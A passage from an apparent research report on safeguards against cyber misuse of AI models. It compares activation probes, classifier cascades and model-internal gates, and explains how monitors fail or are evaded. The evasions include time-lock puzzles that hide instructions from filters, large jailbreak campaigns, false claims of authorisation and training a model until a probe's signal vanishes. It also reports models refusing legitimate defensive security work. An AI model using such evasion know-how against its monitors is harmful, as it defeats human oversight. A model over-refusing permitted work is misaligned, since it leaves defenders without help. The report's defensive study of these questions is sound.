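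The developer would also need to classify borderline text. For example, a bug report may include a short program that triggers a flaw, and the developer has to decide whether that counts as exploit text. Output filters require similar decisions every time a user sends a request. With GRAM, the developer makes them before training, when no user is waiting, and absorption may correct some of the mistakes. But the effect of a wrong decision about a whole type of text stays in the weights until the developer retrains the model.

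### Models that can work out what they are missing

Even after a clean removal, a capable model may regain the missing knowledge. A user could paste in a textbook or let the model search the web, or a strong model might derive a technique from general principles. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable to an attacker who supplies the missing information in a prompt. Rathi and Radford write that very capable models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

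One reply in the LessWrong discussion of a post by Roland and colleagues is that removal still makes misuse harder, because an attacker has to feed the model large amounts of virology, and the company running the model can watch for such material. Rathi and Radford argue similarly that a model with missing knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a text classifier more evidence. Neither form of monitoring helps once a company has released the weights, because the attacker can then run the model privately.

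This reply works better for virology than for software. Someone who pastes long passages about dangerous viruses into a chat stands out, but an attacker who wants an exploit may need to provide only the program's source code, a description of the flaw and a way to run tests, which a defender would also provide when asking for a patch. The model can also learn from its failed attempts by checking whether the program crashes as intended. Removing a cybersecurity module might therefore slow a strong model down without stopping it from building exploits, and a monitor would still have to tell attackers from defenders by their requests and the model's work.

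## Using internal signals to trigger review instead of suppression

A developer who can't separate attack from defence inside the model can still use the activations to decide which requests need review. Software reads the activations without changing them and sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a weaker model or a person when a signal passes a threshold. A false alarm then leads to an extra check, while a gate that acts by mistake may spoil a patch without anyone noticing. But the model keeps its full ability, so this protects only models that the developer runs itself.

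### How a probe scores a text

The signal usually comes from a probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability. For the activation $h_t$ at token $t$:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_t}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled texts. Suppose the activation is $(3, 0.5)$, $w = (1, -2)$ and $b = -1$. The score is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, so the probability of harm is about 0.73.

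Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In 2025 Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% as large as the guarded model.

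Every token gets a score, and the developer has to combine thousands of them into one decision. In an invented example, two texts have 1,000 tokens each, nearly all scoring −2, and the developer flags anything above 0. The harmless text has a single token that scores 8, perhaps the name of an attack tool. The harmful text has a passage of 20 tokens that each score 4.

| Rule for combining scores | Harmless text | Harmful text |
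|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Highest single score | 8 | 4 |
| Highest point of a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight | 3 | 4 |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | −1 | 4 |
| Average of the 8 highest 16-token averages | −1.4 | 3.8 |

The plain average misses the attack because 980 harmless tokens outweigh it. The next two rules catch the attack but also flag the harmless text. The last two catch the attack without flagging the harmless text, though they would miss a harmful phrase of only three tokens.

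*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) proposed the last rule after finding that probes often relied on a few high-scoring tokens. Such probes raised false alarms when sensitive biological or chemical terms appeared in harmless discussions. So a probe can react to vocabulary as a text filter can, even though it has access to the model's internals. At a 1% false positive rate, the new rule and a related change to training increased recall by about 36% relative to earlier probes that score text as it arrives.

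### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has used probes to look for cyber misuse in its public Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes score only what the user sends, before the model answers.

Security experts wrote and labelled short attack requests, along with harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers added ordinary traffic and synthetic conversations, some of which became malicious over several turns. They also built very long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

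Most of the training excluded long prompts, because including them made training 22 times as expensive. Probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. The standard linear probe, which averages over all tokens, missed 99% of long attacks.

An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens to weight. A small network first turns each activation into a shorter list $y_j$, and each of the probe's "heads" computes

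$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

where training sets $q$, which determines the weights, and $v$, which determines the scores. But every token still has some weight, and hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can drown out a short request. The researchers' alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token for each head $k$ and adds up the results:

$$\sum_k \max_j\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

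When a prompt is scored by its highest-scoring token, adding harmless text can't lower the score but can raise it. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of a false alarm. The probe the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise that computes attention-weighted averages over 10 tokens at a time and takes the highest.

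Their results include two language models that read the prompt as text and judged it with fixed instructions.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |
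| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe flagged less than half as many harmless security questions. The percentages are consistent with the probe flagging 20 of 298 questions and Flash flagging 42, so the gap is probably not due to chance. However, the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash and flagged more ordinary coding. It also missed 42% of newly disguised attacks, while Flash missed 21%.

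Kramár and colleagues combine all errors into one weighted figure, which was 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Pro and 2.64% for the selected probe. They write that one probe outperformed every language model, but in their main results Flash and Pro both had lower weighted errors than all the probes. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question, which suits a company whose customers are mostly not security engineers. A company serving security teams would need different weights and might choose a different probe.

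The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, so the researchers combined the two in a cascade. With thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the rule is:

- If the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$, let the request through.
- If it is at or above $\tau_2$, flag the request.
- If it is in between, ask the language model.

Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at less than a tenth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Even a cascade at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost outperformed Flash. The error bars are wide, but the result makes sense only if the two monitors make different mistakes, so that the weaker one can improve on the stronger one by being right in some of the cases where the stronger one is wrong.

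### A probe for long agent sessions

Exploits usually take an agent many steps, so a monitor that reads only the user's messages may miss the important part. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to monitor Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token of a session, including the model's reasoning and tool use. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session, so a score can depend on what the user said much earlier.

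Language models split over 50,000 sessions into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled more than a million chunks as harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe trained on these labels with general-purpose language models that judged each chunk's text along with the preceding context. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. This table compares the probe with Kimi K3, the text monitor that caught the most harmful sessions.

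| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe's large lead on individual chunks almost disappears for whole sessions, because a monitor needs to detect only one harmful chunk to flag a session. The probe's advantage therefore matters a lot to a developer who wants to interrupt the model at the right moment, but little to one who reviews sessions afterwards. Even so, the probe raised its first alarm only after the first harmful chunk in 28% of the harmful sessions, and it never raised one in another 6%.

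With a stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%. But the probe was trained on a million labelled chunks, while the text monitors had only written instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels might close much of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the probe's advantage comes from reading activations.

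On ordinary coding, the text monitor was clearly better, with about one false alarm in 3,217 sessions compared with 18 for the probe. The test somewhat favoured the text monitor, because text monitors evaluated whole sessions while the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on one of the processors already serving the model reduced speed by 4.8%. That is a small slowdown, though larger than the probe's tiny amount of arithmetic would suggest, because users have to wait for each token to be scored before they see it.

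### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's successor to its 2025 classifiers uses a probe to decide which exchanges a text classifier should examine. It screens for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its error rates are a poor guide to how it would perform on cyber traffic, but it is the most thoroughly tested public example of this design.

The 2025 system scored answers separately from requests. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this, so they switched to an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer and request together. It cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller text classifier in front of it. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

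The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which is a problem for a probe that must judge each token as it arrives. A harmful exchange often starts exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar{z}_t$, and weight the penalty at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

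where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless to the probe then hardly count, so it can score the beginning as harmless without being penalised. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm receives a large weight and a heavy penalty.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

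$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.15, so with a threshold of 0 the user would get the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real Claude traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of it to the text classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged passed the second check. According to Anthropic, the system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

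Anthropic also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured. Little of that drop can be due to the probe, because a rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. The probe clearly reduced compute, to about an eighth of what that cascade used. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did, which would be a serious weakness in a cyber monitor if it carried over to harmless security questions.

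Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. No attack got all eight answered that fully. For the cascade of two text classifiers, the rate was 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none 48% of the time. The final system may well be more robust, but the difference is too small to establish that.

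A fixed set of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges provides better evidence that the probe adds something. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Anthropic describes the probe and the text classifier as complementary, each catching things the other misses.

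### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a probe flags 5% of harmless requests and a text classifier flags 1%, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the overall false positive rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 = 0.05\%$$

That is a twentieth of the classifier's own rate, but independence is a strong assumption. A harmless question about how a known exploit works could easily look suspicious to both. If $a$ and $b$ are the two false positive rates and $\phi$ is the correlation between the two monitors' false alarms, the overall rate is

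$$ab + \phi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

This table applies the formula to a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and assumes that the cascade catches 90 of those.

| Correlation | Overall false positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.16% | about 1,600 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | about 2,700 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.48% | about 4,800 | 2% |
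| 0.44 (the maximum) | 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

A correlation of 0.1, which most would call weak, makes the false positive rate more than five times as high as it would be with no correlation. At the maximum correlation, the probe flags everything that the classifier wrongly flags, so it saves computation but prevents no false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues' cascade of two text classifiers gives a rough idea of how correlated classifiers' mistakes are in practice. The smaller classifier passed about 10% of real traffic to the larger one, which was set to flag 0.1% of a public set of chats when used alone. If the two were independent, the cascade would have refused about 0.01% of traffic, but it refused 0.036%. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, and real traffic differs from the public chats, so correlated errors may explain only part of the difference. In the final version,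 the two checks are dependent by design because the probe's score also counts in the second decision.

Recall multiplies too. If each monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, the cascade catches

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90\%$$

Correlation helps here, because if the two monitors miss exactly the same attacks, the cascade still catches 95%. A developer therefore wants two monitors that make different mistakes on harmless requests but the same mistakes on harmful ones. Developers usually make up for lost recall by making the probe more sensitive. If it catches 99% of attacks, the cascade catches about 94%, but the text classifier has to check more requests. Google's rule also limits the loss by letting the probe flag a request by itself when its score is very high.

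A person could also do the final check. If each of the 590 cases in the table's first row took five minutes, reviewing them would take about 49 hours. With a correlation of 0.1, it would take about 230 hours. Human review is also too slow for someone waiting for an answer, so it suits decisions about suspending an account better than decisions about a single reply. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks for monitoring the company's own agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

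Handing the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when Fable is blocked, needs no reviewer. If the alarm is false, the user gets the weaker model's answer, which is slightly worse for a routine patch and much worse for a difficult bug.

### Sparse autoencoder features compared with plain probes

A plain probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates its training examples, even if nobody knows what the pattern means. Triggers built on identified features, such as one for "exploit development", have mostly not been more accurate so far. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent, especially on prompts unlike those in training.

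The SAE equation suggests one reason. Applying a plain probe's weights $w$ to an activation $x$ gives

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot b + w \cdot \epsilon(x)$$

A classifier given only the features can't use the last term, which comes from whatever the SAE failed to capture. A plain probe can use any evidence of harmful intent in that term.

Later results are more mixed. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that SAE-based probes did better than plain ones when little computation was available at inference. This is possible because an SAE, though it discards some information, also sets weak features to zero. A classifier can then take each feature's highest value over a long text without picking up as much noise. In the AxBench tests, SAE features chosen with labelled examples did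 almost as well as a plain probe at detection.

Single neurons show a similar trade-off. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

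Features and neurons have two practical advantages over plain probes that accuracy scores don't measure. A developer can use them before collecting labelled examples, which helps with a new kind of attack. They also give a reviewer a hint about why an alarm went off. If a "malware" feature was active, the reviewer can check whether the user was analysing malware or writing it, while a plain probe gives only a number. The plain probe is the better default for a high-volume filter with plenty of labelled data.

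### Reviewing training transcripts by feature

When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, it used SAE features to search transcripts from training for bad behaviour. According to the model's system card, it selected transcripts in which chosen features had activations in the top percentile. These transcripts became candidates for review, and the features didn't change what the model did.

Selecting transcripts by rank makes the review workload predictable. The top 1% of 100,000 transcripts is always 1,000, whether the model misbehaved in 5 of the 100,000 or in 5,000, so the number selected is no evidence of how common the behaviour is. Reviewers also can't estimate the search's recall unless they read a random sample of the transcripts below the cut-off.

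When a feature was active only because the model was writing fiction, Anthropic spent some time reading the transcript unnecessarily. A gate on the same feature would have changed the model's behaviour in every such transcript.

### What a probe detects

A probe finds a pattern that correlates with harmful requests, which may be unrelated to the circuit that builds an exploit. This is especially clear with Google's probes, which score the user's prompt before the model starts its answer, and so before any exploit exists. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly by running recorded sessions from other models through Beam, so it learned from Beam's activations while Beam read other models' attacks as well as while it produced its own.

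In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from access to the computation that produced a behaviour. Their monitors had to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction hidden in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original run. Others used a run of the same model on an altered copy of the conversation, such as a paraphrase or the same words in another format.

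Access to the original run consistently helped, but it raised the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was sometimes larger when a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. If the same is true for cyber misuse, which nobody has tested, most of a probe's accuracy comes from the model's general understanding of the conversation, which a text classifier could also get by reading it.

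High accuracy on a test set doesn't show what a probe detects either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a monitor can score 0.998 on the same kind of measure without identifying malicious content, for example by picking up another difference between the two sets of texts. The linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks caught 86% of short ones, so the pattern it relied on evidently depended on prompt length.

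A probe can still be used to trigger review even if it detects only a correlate of the behaviour. But the correlation can weaken when the traffic or the model changes, so the developer has to keep testing the probe on new examples. Training the model to score well on the probe is also risky, because it could remove the signal and leave the behaviour. Alfano and colleagues list that as an open question.

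## Whether internal gates are more precise than output filters

Researchers have tested probes directly against text filters, since both give each request a score. Gates that change what the model does are harder to compare with filters. No published test appears to compare a text filter with a feature gate, a weight edit or a removable module on cybersecurity work by measuring both how many attacks each one stops and how much legitimate work it disrupts. For now, the case for gates depends on indirect evidence and on arguments about what each safeguard could do in principle.

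### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would test each safeguard on the same model with the same requests. Otherwise, a gate on a small open model could look worse than a filter on Claude only because the small model writes poor patches even without the gate.

The harmful and harmless requests also need to resemble each other. If the harmful ones are more technical, a safeguard can score well by reacting to technical language. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) avoids this by using benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task that are as similar as possible in subject, level of detail and complexity. It tests how models answer, but a developer could use the same kind of prompts to compare safeguards.

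The testers have to agree on what counts as harm, because Anthropic and an authorised penetration tester would score the same blocked exploit request differently.

Comparing the precision of two methods also requires equal recall. Kasliwal and colleagues tried to tune the methods they compared with C-Δθ, their circuit-restricted weight edit, to similar refusal rates on harmful prompts, but some rates still differed widely. For sexual content in Llama-3.2-3B, conditional steering refused only 0.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.8% for C-Δθ, but it also refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 50.4%. These figures therefore don't show which method is more precise.

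Finally, the test has to count permitted tasks the model fails as well as those the safeguard refuses, because a broken model would look safe if the test counted only harmful answers. *REINS* (2026), which describes a gate that suppresses harmful SAE features and amplifies refusal features, reports that some earlier SAE methods only looked safe because the model's output had collapsed.

If a gate spoils 1% of permitted work and a filter blocks 2%, such a test would need roughly 2,300 permitted tasks per safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

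### What researchers have measured

This table shows how far the existing evidence is from that test.

| Safeguard | Measure of harm stopped | Measure of damage to permitted work | Closest cybersecurity test | Compared directly with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Attacks caught | Refusals on real traffic, harmless requests flagged | Attack requests and agent sessions | Probes |
| Probe-triggered review | Attacks caught | Harmless requests and coding sessions flagged | Attack requests and agent sessions | Text filters |
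| Feature gate | Hazardous questions answered wrongly, harmful requests refused | General-knowledge scores | Multiple-choice questions | Weight edits, fine-tuning, prompting |
| Weight edit | Harmful requests refused, attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused, general benchmarks | Multiple-choice questions | Feature gates, steering |
| Removable module | Prediction error on removed subjects | Prediction error on other subjects | Text of security papers | Data filtering, LoRA adapters, unlearning |

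Nobody can convert the measures in the last three rows into a false positive rate for a security team, because a model that loses one point of general knowledge might write patches as well as before or much worse. Roland and colleagues argue that restricting a capability, as their removable modules do, gives stronger assurance against jailbreaks than classifying requests. They may be right, but they didn't test a text filter.

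The direct tests of probes are more informative, and their results are mixed. In the best-controlled test, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and two text classifiers on similar data and set each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of recorded weapons-related attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past the better text classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions, so safeguards with the same refusal rate on general chat can evidently differ in how often they flag harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.

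*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a classifier that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with several text-based classifiers, on kinds of data the activation classifier hadn't seen in training. The table includes the three text-based classifiers whose false positive rates were closest to the activation classifier's. "Hidden instructions" are commands an attacker plants in material the model will read.

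| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (text) | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama model given instructions (text) | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Activation classifier, strict threshold | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard is far better at plainly harmful requests and far worse at disguised ones, probably in part because its developers built it to sort content by harmfulness, not mainly to detect hidden instructions. None of these tests is specific to cybersecurity. In Google's cyber tests, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged fewer harmless security questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but it flagged ordinary coding more often.

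Reading activations sometimes reduces false alarms and sometimes increases them. Even if probes were clearly more precise than output filters, that would only support reading activations, not switching off parts of the model.

### The theoretical case for acting inside the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to argue that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety. Their two main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

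The best-known puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and "mod" means the remainder after division. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ a total of $t$ times, one after another. The maker knows the primes and can shrink the exponent first:

$$e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1), \qquad r^{2^t} \bmod n = r^e \bmod n$$

If $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, then $n = 77$. The solver squares ten times, keeping the remainder each time, and gets 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and gets $2^4 = 16$ almost at once. With huge primes and a very large $t$, the maker could take seconds and the solver days.

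The result on prompt filters concerns an untrusted model that answers some prompts harmfully. The filter's developers can train it by querying the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. It must also accept a large and varied supply of harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that for any such supply, there is some model and some source of malicious prompts for which the filter can't distinguish the malicious prompts from the harmless ones. The attacker hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't.

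The paper also proves versions of the result in which the attacker and the model use cryptographic keys. These versions hold for much more powerful filters but require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters that applies even when the filter sees both the prompt and the answer, and it may be more powerful than the model. For every model, there is another model of similar speed and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. The standard depends on an "oracle", which represents an answer's effects in the world and which neither the model nor the filter can consult while running.

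"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that safety can't come from filters that treat the model as a black box, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for working on a model's internals, but it doesn't show that a gate would work.

Both results establish that troublesome models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they build for prompt filters is contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost over $60 million. That is a good reason to distrust any guarantee of perfect filtering, but it doesn't show how many debugging requests a filter wrongly blocks in ordinary use. The results involve precision only in requiring that the filter accept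 most harmless prompts.

The prompt result doesn't rule out internal methods. Once the model has unlocked the instruction, the instruction is somewhere in its computation, where a probe or gate might detect it. But Ball and colleagues don't prove that any method can recognise it, let alone with few errors, and an output filter might also catch the answer that follows. In the output result, neither a gate nor a filter could consult the oracle.

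Ball and colleagues also point out that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to judge whether an answer is harmful. Exploit code partly meets this condition, since a tester can often run it to see whether it works, but running it won't show whether the user has permission to attack the target.

### Residual harm under limited filters

A more recent argument is about filters that can check only a few of a model's possible answers. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the fact that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. They then consider filters that can query the model at most $q$ times per prompt before choosing an answer. If $\rho$ is the share of final answers that are harmful, they argue that

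$$\rho \geq c_q > 0$$

for some constant $c_q$, so that some harm always gets through.

As stated, this claim can't apply to every filter, because one that replaced all answers with a refusal would let no harm through. It can apply only to filters that must pass on one of the model's own answers. Even then, the floor could be tiny. Suppose each answer to a prompt has a 42% chance of being harmful, and a perfect judge picks the safest of $q$ independent answers. Harm gets through only if all of them are harmful, which has a probability of $0.42^q$, or about 3% for four answers and about one in a million for 16.

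Dutt and colleagues found much higher floors on the rate of harmful answers in their experiments. With a filter that picked the least risky-looking answer, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 gave harmful answers 42% of the time with one query, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model, the figures were 24%, 12% and 9%. Either the models answered some prompts harmfully nearly every time, or the filters often failed to detect harm.

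The filters were weak enough to make the second explanation plausible. Most of them scored answers mainly by keywords, and the researchers also used keywords to decide which final answers were harmful. The filter they call "white-box-inspired" added rules about length and confidence but did not read activations. The researchers also used no harmless prompts to measure how often the filters blocked answers wrongly. The experiments are fair evidence that crude filters let many harmful answers through, but they provide little evidence about trained classifiers like Anthropic's.

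The theoretical argument also applies to most gates. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, even after someone clamps a feature or edits the weights. Harmful answers would therefore remain possible in a gated model under Dutt and colleagues' definition.

### When a tester and a criminal need the same exploit

The main objection to gating exploit construction is that a penetration tester and a criminal may need the model to perform the same computation. Anthropic's categories separate the two only by who is doing the work and what authorisation they have.

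Suppose a developer had a perfect detector for exploit construction. It never reacts to debugging, patching or the word "unsafe", and it never misses an exploit. In one month it flags 1,000 requests, of which 900 come from people with permission to test the system they are attacking. As a detector of exploits, it has a precision of 100%. As a detector of harm, its precision is

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000} = 10\%$$

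Better interpretability can't raise this figure, because the detector already identifies exploits perfectly. If the only harmful requests it flags are unauthorised exploits, and it treats authorised and unauthorised ones alike, its precision for harm is the product of two shares:

$$\Pr(\text{exploit} \mid \text{flagged}) \times \Pr(\text{unauthorised} \mid \text{exploit})$$

A better detector can raise the share of flagged requests that are exploits, but the share of exploits that are unauthorised depends on who uses the model.

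The two factors correspond to two kinds of error. One is an error about what the user is doing, such as blocking someone who is tidying up Rust code. Access to the model's internals might reduce errors of this kind. The other is an error about who the user is, such as blocking an authorised tester who really is writing an exploit.

The objection is weaker for tasks that few people have a good reason to do. Anthropic prohibits ransomware because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. If 95% of requests to build ransomware were criminal, a perfect ransomware detector would have 95% precision in detecting harm. Gates may therefore suit ransomware better than exploits, even though exploit construction is the usual example in arguments for gating.

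### Whether activations carry the missing context

One reply is that a model may represent the context of a request as well as its subject. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) offers some evidence for this, reporting that a probe could tell what a user wanted from a conversation, such as celebration or blunt criticism. When both kinds of request contained an explicit instruction, the probe scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on four models, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.69. So models infer purposes that vocabulary alone doesn't reveal. But detecting that a user wants praise is quite different from detecting that a user has a client's permission to attack a server.

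Schwarz (2026) ran a harder test in *The Entanglement Wall*, first training simple probes on five open models to separate obviously harmful requests from ordinary instructions. Schwarz then applied the probes to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one user might want to deploy a piece of malware, and the other to analyse the same malware during an authorised investigation.

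On the original kind of data, the probes scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. On the matched pairs, the figure fell to between 70% and 86%, depending on the model. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 on one Llama model.

The probes still usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than its harmless partner, but that isn't enough to set a threshold that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair and 3 and 2 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one that scored 4.

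Other probes trained on the same broad data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, they could distinguish the two kinds of request on all three models he tried. Text classifiers trained on the broad data were also less accurate on the matched pairs. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the training examples, and a developer could fix it for a text filter as well as for a probe. XSTest, a common collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, barely revealed the problem, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a safeguard will let defenders work.

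Schwarz's pairs are synthetic, and each request makes its purpose reasonably clear, which a careful criminal would avoid. Activations depend only on the model and the text it has processed. If a tester and a criminal send the same conversation to the same model, the activations will be the same apart from small rounding differences, so no probe or gate could tell the two users apart. Any evidence of authorisation in the activations must come from the conversation, the files or the developer's instructions, all of which a text classifier can also read, although the model may interpret that evidence better than a small classifier does.

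A user can also fake the context of a conversation by claiming to be an authorised tester, and the model cannot check the claim. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how models responded to such claims in 2,390 real prompts, all for legitimate work, from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role and 11.6% of the others.

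Prompts that mention authorisation may concern more sensitive work, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When the researchers removed the authorisation claims and left the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that people often lie about authorisation to get past safeguards. The rates are out of date because the models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are from 2024. The difficulty remains, because a model that trusts such claims to avoid obstructing defenders also helps liars.

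### Tying safeguards to verified users

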